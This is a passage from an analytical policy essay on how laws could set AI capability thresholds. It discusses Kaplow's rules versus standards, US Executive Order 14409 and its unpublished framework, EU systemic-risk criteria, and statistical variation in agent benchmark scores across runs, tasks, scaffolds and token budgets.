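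This is weaker support for a legal test score than it appears. The survey defined a capability threshold as a level of capability together with adequate safeguards, so respondents who agreed did not necessarily endorse a duty that begins at a given score. The statement that thresholds should be at least partly numerical scored only 0.62, and about a third of respondents were neutral. The survey also included no direct question about whether thresholds were appropriate. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive.

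Respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and that account for uncertainty (1.38). They also agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). People in the private sector, about a fifth of the sample, were less worried about those limitations than everyone else (0.67 against 1.46).

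## The case for leaving the decision to a regulator

On a third view, the limitations that worried these experts are a reason to keep the number out of the law. The legislature would describe the danger in general terms, and a regulator with technical staff would decide which models present it, using test scores as one kind of evidence.

An official using judgment can catch mistakes that a formula cannot. An official who read DeepSeek-R1's transcripts would have seen that unfinished answers had lowered its score and ordered another run. If a model scored 52 and 48, on either side of a threshold, an official could ask for twenty more runs or look at which tasks the model solved.

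### Specifying the law before or after

Louis Kaplow's economic analysis of legal drafting, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), is the usual starting point for this choice. Under a rule, such as "no driving above 55 miles an hour", lawmakers settle what the law requires before anyone drives, while under a standard, such as "no driving at an excessive speed", a court or agency settles most of that afterwards. Rules cost more to write because lawmakers have to investigate in advance, but standards cost more to use because companies must pay for advice on what the law will turn out to mean and the authority must investigate each case. Rules are therefore cheaper overall when the same question comes up often.

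In simplified form, a rule is cheaper when

F < n × d

Here F is the cost of writing the rule, n is the number of cases it decides before it goes out of date, and d is the extra cost of deciding each case without it. Suppose a good hacking test costs $3 million to design and lasts a year, and each decision without it costs an extra $200,000. The rule saves money only if it decides more than 15 cases. With eight frontier models a year, case-by-case judgment adds $1.6 million, which is less than the cost of the test. With 200 models it adds $40 million, which is far more. On these figures, the argument for judgment is strongest while few companies work at the frontier.

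Companies that never come before the authority are also affected, because they still have to guess what it would decide. Kaplow notes that people who cannot predict how a standard will be applied may take too much care or too little. The problem shrinks if the authority publishes its decisions, since other companies can learn more from each one about where the line is.

### Why a published number can fail

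Public tests can become too easy within months. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose reviews every six months, but if the Commission replaced the tests by delegated act, the time allowed for objections could take up half of that interval. An authority with discretion could change its tests as soon as they stopped separating strong models from weak ones.

A published threshold also lets companies aim just below it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, warns of this for computation thresholds, and the same applies to test scores. If the threshold is 50, a developer can aim for 49, but a developer who knows only that it lies between 40 and 60 has to stay below 40 to be sure. Secrecy therefore works like a guard band whose width the developer has to guess, and it also makes developers of harmless models hold back.

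Some tests are dangerous to publish. A realistic hacking task may rely on a software flaw that nobody has repaired, and a good set of questions about biological weapons would show an attacker which steps matter most. Developers could also train their models on published tasks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some of the secrecy around the US government's classified cyber benchmark may be unavoidable. These reasons justify withholding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are much weaker grounds for keeping secret which kinds of ability matter or how the decision is made.

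### Executive Order 14409

The United States is now trying this approach for cyber capability. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to do two things.

Section 3(a) required the agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA, the agency responsible for electronic intelligence, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

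Section 3(b) required them to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, for example to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose them together.

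Under section 3(c), the order creates no mandatory licence or permit requirement for releasing a model. On paper, designation therefore creates no duty, and the NSA's decision only makes a voluntary review possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the order does not define a covered frontier model.

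In Kaplow's terms, the order is a hybrid of a rule and a standard. Officials set a threshold in advance, as with a rule, but companies that have not seen it must guess, as under a standard. The classified score also has measurement error, and an outsider cannot check how officials treat a model close to the threshold.

### A framework that few people have read

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some smaller companies also attended.

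The public knows the contents only from people at those briefings, who told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, which anyone can download, so it could treat two models with the same hacking ability differently because of how their developers release them. The order itself mentions only cyber capability.

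The government has refused to release the text of the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records, which include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

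### The government's reasons

When Trump signed the order, the White House said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", PBS reported. Its alternative was a narrow, voluntary process. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the administration as trying to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China.

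The government's reasons for keeping the framework secret have changed. In August an official told Axios that the government was not obliged to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. The October letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a cybersecurity information-sharing law, the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice, and commercial secrecy, since the names of trusted partners came from companies' customer lists.

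Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold the partners' names, but not the criteria for deciding which models are covered. The national security claim is harder to assess. It relies on an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. Whether a government may lawfully apply secret criteria is a separate question of fair notice and due process.

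### Licensing in effect

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is not voluntary, citing what happened in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Protect Democracy says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

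On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner concludes that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, and that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one.

The sequence supports Conner's conclusion about pressure, but it does not show that the classified threshold decided either case. Both cases happened before the agencies had finished the framework, and the government used export-control powers against Anthropic, not the order. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects more to one president being able to decide in secret who gets a powerful model first. Conner imagines the Republican National Committee receiving early access before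 an election while its Democratic counterpart does not. Conner would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

Some critics on the right also object to the scheme, including the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, which calls it a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". A commentary in War on the Rocks argues instead, from the same events, that the country needs the kind of licensing body that the order disclaims, because unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese models. A regulator with discretion could address that concern, provided companies knew what it would require of them and when.

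### A public screen beside secret tests

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, starts by accepting that security review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. De Mooy then asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

- What makes a model covered?
- How long can review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
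- Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a determination is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

The published order only partly answers these questions. It names the NSA Director as the decision-maker and gives a period of "up to 30 days", but De Mooy points out that it leaves open when the period starts and what happens when it ends. De Mooy wants release to follow automatically unless officials invoke a defined legal power and give their reasons.

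For the first question, De Mooy proposes combining a public screen with classified tests. Under export-control law, the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key length or computer performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, the screen could be an amount of computation or a level of automated hacking ability. A developer whose model crossed that threshold would know to expect a review, and the outcome would depend on the classified tests.

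This would make measurement errors do less harm. A model that crossed the public screen by chance would face an unnecessary review but would not automatically be designated. The screen is hard to place because setting it too close to the secret threshold would reveal that threshold, while setting it too far below would send many harmless models to review. Because a screen based on computation alone would miss some dangerous models, De Mooy would add tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for later training that changes what a model can do.

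### Unequal knowledge

A published rule is available to start-ups and large companies alike. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other organisations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, told the president in a letter that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. The organisations accepted that officials may need to withhold some parts of the framework.

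Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller developers of open models fear customers will prefer closed products that seem "government-approved". Being outside the scheme could also help these developers avoid its delays. A small developer of closed models has less to gain, and may have to decide whether to submit a model without having read the terms.

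The large companies' advantage is real but probably smaller than the complaint suggests. Some smaller firms attended the August meeting, and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies that attended learned the procedure and gained contacts they could ask questions, but there is no public evidence that they learned the score at which a model becomes covered.

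### Uncertainty as a legal category in the EU

The EU also leaves much to judgment, but it publishes its criteria. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that these criteria have not produced legal certainty. In finance, "systemic risk" means that one failure can spread through connected institutions, and regulators have past crises to study. The AI Act extends the term to harms to health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, for which there is much less evidence. Carey argues that the Act uses the term as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, and attaches legal duties to it without resolving that uncertainty.

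Carey argues that this matters partly because regulators must find experts to tell them what the category contains, and the experts may change their minds. EU fishing rules, for example, controlled the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch mainly large ones. Carey also objects that the Act's thresholds compare new models with earlier ones and do not identify the harm the law is meant to prevent. Developers then make much of the decision, because they carry out the risk assessments and help to write the code of practice. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can quantify.

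Part of this criticism does not apply to the Act as written. Article 51 can also cover models below the computation threshold, through their capabilities or by designation, whereas Carey says the threshold assumes that such models pose no systemic risk. Providers can also estimate their computation before training, although Carey finds that the threshold gives no certainty in advance.

A more general reply, based on Kaplow's analysis, is that postponing a decision can be sensible when legislators know less than a regulator will know in two years. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. Carey concedes that regulation is essential and, citing the legal scholar Julia Black, that detailed rules can stop regulators from adapting. The criticism is therefore a weak argument for replacing "systemic risk" with a fixed number.

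The objection about legal certainty is stronger against the way the Act divides the work between providers and the Commission. A standard normally relies on an authority to fill in its meaning, but Article 51(1)(a) requires providers to classify their own models first. A provider whose model is below the computation threshold but close to the leaders on public tests has to guess how the Commission would classify the model, and risks a fine if it guesses wrong.

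## How much scores change when the same test is repeated

When the same agent repeats a test with hundreds of tasks under the same conditions, its score typically varies by one or two percentage points. That is enough to decide whether a duty applies to a model near the threshold, but a developer can reduce this variation by repeating the test and averaging the scores. The choice of tasks often adds a larger error, which repeating the test does not reduce.

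### Why the same agent gets different scores

Scores vary partly because a language model picks each token by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs still differ in practice at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token, because computers round off decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how a server divides and groups its work. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

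An agent builds on what it has already written, so a small early difference can change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts at the same programming task, both at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical, but the attempts split at the 94th, where one had "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first attempt searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Attempts usually diverged within the first 1% of their length, and for one agent temperature 0 only moved the median split from the 5th token to the 56th.

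Some variation comes from outside the model. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing-dependent crash caused by an agent's simultaneous tool calls interfering with one another. In the same study, the model Kimi K2.6 came last, largely because an outside service garbled its instructions to its tools. An official test protocol has to state whether such runs count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) excludes runs that end because credit ran out or the test environment failed. This is sensible if testers fix the exclusions beforehand, since a developer who decides afterwards which crashes to ignore can influence its own score.

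Graders can vary too. A program can check whether repaired software works, but for open-ended work the grader is often another model. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) rescored the same records of agents' research and found a median change of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the same judge model, and 0.08 with a different one. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge a contest between agents built on the same two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of those cases each picked the agent from its own model family. Using one judge throughout makes scores more consistent, but repeating the test with that judge will not reveal its bias.

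### 60,000 attempts at coding tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues made the fullest measurement of run-to-run variation in their main experiment. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in each of which an agent must fix a reported fault in real software. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a simple one called nano-agent that the researchers wrote and the fuller R2E-Gym. In each scaffold, they tested the model at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developer suggests. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

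The table gives the average share of tasks solved, followed by the standard deviation, which shows how far a single run typically is from that average.

| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
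| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each configuration, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Three of the six standard deviations at temperature 0 were above 1.5, and none was lower than its counterpart at the suggested temperature. A regulator therefore cannot remove the variation by requiring temperature 0. Such a requirement could also lower scores. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

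These models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, and the experiment covers only one kind of work. The spread depends mainly on how many tasks an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the scores of an agent that solves nearly everything will vary little. The scores of a model close to a 50% or 70% threshold can vary far more. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variation because early differences have more steps to grow, but they did not test this.

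### Steady totals from unsteady tasks

Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than overall scores do. Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, which gave 32 test points. The model passed 15 of these every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality index nevertheless had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

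Lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. The index also averages the pass rate with five scores from a model judge, which makes it steadier than the pass rate alone. If the attempts were independent, the pass rate from a single run would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, based on the tallies for the 32 points.

Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026), in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, found even more variation between runs. Their 200 multiple-choice questions require an agent to operate a chemistry simulator, which always returns the same output for the same input, so it adds no randomness. Over four runs, GPT-5.1 got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time, and switched between right and wrong on the other 118, or 59%. Its total scores were 54%, 49%, 55.5% and 48%.

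One model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points over its last three runs. For four other models, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 2.8 (GPT-5.4). Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the differences are large enough that a single error margin for all models looks unsafe. Sediqin and colleagues also found large differences between agents on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, the results for 18% to 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs.

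Run-to-run variation causes the most trouble when a duty is triggered by a single feat, such as completing one particular simulated cyberattack unaided. Such a rule needs to specify how many successes, in how many attempts, count as having the ability.

### Calculating the error in a pass rate

For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the textbook standard error is

E = √(p(1 − p) / n)

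A pass rate of 69% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.07 points. That figure combines two sources of chance: the luck of each attempt, and the luck of which tasks the test's designers happened to include. To separate them, let pᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task i. The part due to the attempts is R, and the part due to the choice of tasks is T:

R² = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

T² = (variance of the pᵢ) / n

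R² and T² add up to p(1 − p)/n. Running the whole test k times and averaging the results reduces only R:

E = √(T² + R²/k)

The formulas assume that tasks and attempts are independent. If a server fault spoils fifty tasks at once, that assumption fails and the true error is larger than the calculated error.

Suppose a duty begins at 70% on a 500-task test, and an agent's long-run average on those tasks is 69%, so its developer should not owe the duty. If R is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a single run will still reach 70% about 25% of the time. The average of ten runs has an error of 1.5/√10, or 0.47 points, and will reach 70% about 2% of the time.

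Now suppose the law is about coding ability in general, the 500 tasks are a random sample of coding work, and the agent's true pass rate across all such work is 69%. The total error in a single run is 2.07 points. Variation between attempts contributes 1.5 points, and the choice of tasks contributes √(2.07² − 1.5²), or about 1.4 points. Repeating the test on the same tasks does not reduce this second error.

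| Runs averaged | Error if only the 500 tasks matter | Chance of reaching 70% | Error if they are a sample | Chance of reaching 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 points | 25% | 2.07 points | 31% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 7% | 1.57 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 2% | 1.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.15 | almost none | 1.43 | 24% |

Ten runs are enough to nearly settle whether the duty applies under the first reading of the law. Under the second reading, the developer is about as uncertain after ten runs as it was after a single run under the first.

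Smaller tests have larger errors. With the same mix of easy, hard and uncertain tasks, scores on a 100-task test have a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the Californian developer's scores of 52 on Monday and 48 on Tuesday are ordinary. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested using only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to save money. With 50 tasks, the standard deviation is 4.7 points for one run and 2.7 for the average of three. Both exceed the 2.5 points they considered unusually large.

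### A threshold stated in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a length of time, which might appeal to a legislator because it is easier to picture than a percentage. It times human experts on a set of tasks and then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%.

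METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the test. The test had few very long tasks, and for most of these METR had guessed rather than measured how long a human would take. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein wrote in a post that it was no exaggeration to call the measurement "extremely noisy".

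In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More long tasks should help measure strong models more precisely, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure in METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

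If a legal duty began at a time horizon anywhere between 5.3 and 66 hours, METR's result could not establish at the usual 95% standard whether the duty applied to Opus 4.6. The ends of that interval are about 3.6 doublings apart. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the interval covers about eleven months of progress at the frontier. By comparison, the EU's 30% tolerance on training computation creates a grey zone of a little over five months.

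More attempts at the same tasks would do little to narrow the interval. In a March review of its methods, METR (2026) identified the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in each direction. It had only about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Leaving out the tasks it had made public lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. The January revision of the task set had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, even though the old and new sets overlapped heavily.

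METR's intervals also leave out errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that including them widens the intervals by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An hour is also not a uniform unit of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that an agent can advance from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A margin of "a factor of two" would therefore be generous at some thresholds and strict at others.

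### Which quantity the law should name

A rule that triggers a duty at "70% on this benchmark" does not fully specify the quantity to be measured, which measurement specialists call the measurand. The 70% could refer to the agent's score in a particular run, its average score on the listed tasks, or its expected score on all tasks of that kind.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeat scores on the chemistry test had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so its average on those 200 questions is known quite precisely. But the questions come from only 21 simulated situations. When Zhang and colleagues treated the situations as a sample, the 95% interval for the model's average accuracy across them ran from 77.8% to 92.6%. Sonnet would therefore be safely above an 80% threshold on these 200 questions, but it would be undecided whether its average across situations like these exceeds 80%.

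The existing laws define their triggers differently. Article 3(64) of the AI Act refers to a model's "capabilities", which suggests something wider than any list of questions. A Californian framework that promises safeguards if a model solves half of 100 named tasks refers only to those tasks, though it may not settle whether one run is enough.

A fixed list of tasks gives a developer more certainty, because repeating the test can settle all but the closest cases. But a score on 500 particular tasks matters only as a sign of the real danger, which the list may represent badly. Wider ability is closer to what legislators want to control, but the formula for T then understates the problem, because it assumes that the test's designers drew their tasks at random from a defined field, which they rarely do. One workable compromise is to attach the duty to the average on a published list and consider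 the error from task choice when setting the threshold. An authority that designates models case by case could look at wider ability directly.

The rule must also specify how many attempts an agent gets. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. Counting at least one success in five attempts as a pass suits dangers where an attacker can keep trying, while success every time matters more where a single failure would expose the attacker. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the agent would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The actual figure of 52.9% suggests that many tasks were beyond this agent however often it tried.

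METR's 50% has the same ambiguity. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have a 50% chance on every task. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a separate statistical analysis, adds that the horizon describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty. A duty worded as "able to do a day's expert work" would leave a court to decide how difficult the work must be and how reliably the model must complete it.

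### How many runs are enough

If the measurand is the average on a fixed list, the number of runs depends on how close the model is to the threshold. To keep the chance of a result on the wrong side below 5%, the developer needs

k ≥ (1.645 × R / d)²

where d is the distance between the true average and the threshold. With R at 1.5 points, a model two points away needs two runs, a model one point away needs seven, and a model half a point away needs 25. At a tenth of a point the number is 609, so some results will always need a separate rule for doubtful readings, such as a guard band. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend more runs, nine for a two-point difference and 36 for one point, because they compare two agents whose scores both contain error and also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

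The number of runs has to be fixed in advance. Suppose a duty covers models that score at least 70%, and a model's true average is 71%. Each run has about a 25% chance of falling below 70%. A developer who was allowed up to five runs and could stop at the first low score would escape the duty about three times in four.

A frontier company can afford seven or 25 runs. The 120 runs in the coding experiment used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million each. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, one run costs about $1,070, seven cost $7,500 and 25 cost $27,000, far less than the $1 million that a single violation of SB 53 can cost. Time may be a tighter limit. METR's six attempts at each task should take about a day, but restarts, repairs and checks for cheating usually extend the process to one or two weeks.

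If the test is meant to measure wider ability, the developer needs more tasks instead. To keep the same 5% risk for a model one point from the threshold, a test with one attempt per task would need about 5,800 tasks. Running them would take about 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $12,000 at the same price, which is less than twelve runs of the existing 500 tasks would cost. Most of the expense would come from writing and checking the 5,300 new tasks.

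## Whether the law is judging a model or an agent

More runs and more tasks make a score more precise, but only for the setup tested. The same model may score many points higher or lower with a different scaffold, better tools, clearer instructions or a larger budget, and repeating the tests won't remove that difference. A threshold for "the model" is therefore incomplete unless the law specifies a setup.

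### The same model in different setups

In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved about 64% of the tasks in the simple scaffold and 35% in the fuller one, a gap far wider than the variation between runs. If a duty began at 50%, the choice of scaffold would determine whether the duty applied to Devstral-2. Qwen3-32B scored 7.5 points higher in the fuller scaffold, so a regulator could not correct for the scaffold by adding or subtracting the same amount for every model.

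Stronger models also show such gaps. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding test SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own product. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found a median spread of 15.6 points between scaffolds for the same model, compared with 5.4 points between repeat entries with the same model and scaffold. Teams put different amounts of effort into their entries, so the scaffold may not explain the whole 15.6-point spread. A scaffold can also change while keeping its name. One pairing of model and scaffold, listed under the same names each time, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks on three different dates.

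Small tests cannot always show whether a score changed because of the setup or by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, once each. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to four tasks, but the noise in a single trial was about two tasks.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the setup more systematically. Their agents had to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images, answer astronomy questions, identify DNA regions that help switch genes on, and predict how RNA folds. For each task, the agent could find and run a published specialist model. The researchers varied five things: how much they told the agent about the specialist model, whether the agent reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, its time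 limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and the size of its language model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each task, for 8,640 runs in total.

Among runs with a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from chance differences between repeats of the same configuration, and 46% came from changing the configuration. Averaging ten independent runs of each configuration would cut the chance variance to a tenth, so configuration would account for about 90% of the remaining variance. Part of that 90% would reflect the size of the language model rather than its setup.

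Varying the information had the largest effect. Depending on the task, it moved the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the run-to-run standard deviation, while varying model size moved it by 0.2 to 1.3 times. Claude Sonnet 5, however, gained more from extra time than from extra information. With only four tasks, the study cannot show which feature of a setup matters most in general, and the Sonnet result suggests that the answer depends on the model.

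### How much a larger budget adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models on five benchmarks, keeping the scaffold fixed and varying the number of tokens a model could use on each attempt. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, let the models submit answers repeatedly and, in half the attempts, told them whether each answer was right.

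| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

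The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. Testing with a modest fixed budget may therefore underestimate the newest models most. The institute had also tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

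A larger token budget can also make little difference. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget would barely have raised one model's success rate on hacking tasks, although the model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed.

### Why repetition does not remove the difference

Averaging more runs cannot remove such gaps, because each setup has its own average. Devstral-2's two results are both correct, because each measures the model with a different scaffold.

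The scaffold can change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) swapped scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Opus 4.5 resorted to reading images 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in another scaffold, CORE-Agent.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculated how far more tasks can help. Their main data came from a public leaderboard with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well a ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and scaffolds of the same kind:

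reliability = V / (V + F/a + T/n + E/(a × n))

*V* is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *F* is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, *T* is the same for tasks, and *E* is the remaining variance. The test uses *a* scaffolds and *n* tasks. Adding tasks shrinks the terms containing *T* and *E* towards zero but leaves *F*/*a* unchanged.

Rankings of fixed model-and-scaffold pairs had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models alone had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have added no more than 0.10. On a web-browsing benchmark, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153, which implies that F/a is more than five times as large as V. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. They also concern rankings, whereas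 a legal threshold depends on the score itself. Hardy and colleagues found scores substantially less reliable than rankings.

### Four things the law could measure

A legislator who refers to a model's capability could mean the bare model, which answers in text without tools. The provider can test it, and so can anyone with access to its weights, the numbers set by training. The provider is plainly responsible for the result, which should stay much the same until somebody trains the model further. But even a multiple-choice test needs a prompt and a limit on how much text the model can produce, and too low a limit ruined DeepSeek-R1's score in the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues. A bare model also cannot break into a computer, so a law that covered only bare models would leave out much of what legislators want to control.

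The model as sold comes with instructions, tools and safety filters that the provider controls. Customers and authorities can test this version through ordinary access. However, a filter that makes the model refuse hacking requests lowers the model's score without removing its ability to hack, and the provider can change the filter at short notice. Users of an open model can often remove such safeguards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly reject safeguards as a reason for keeping a model out of the systemic-risk class.

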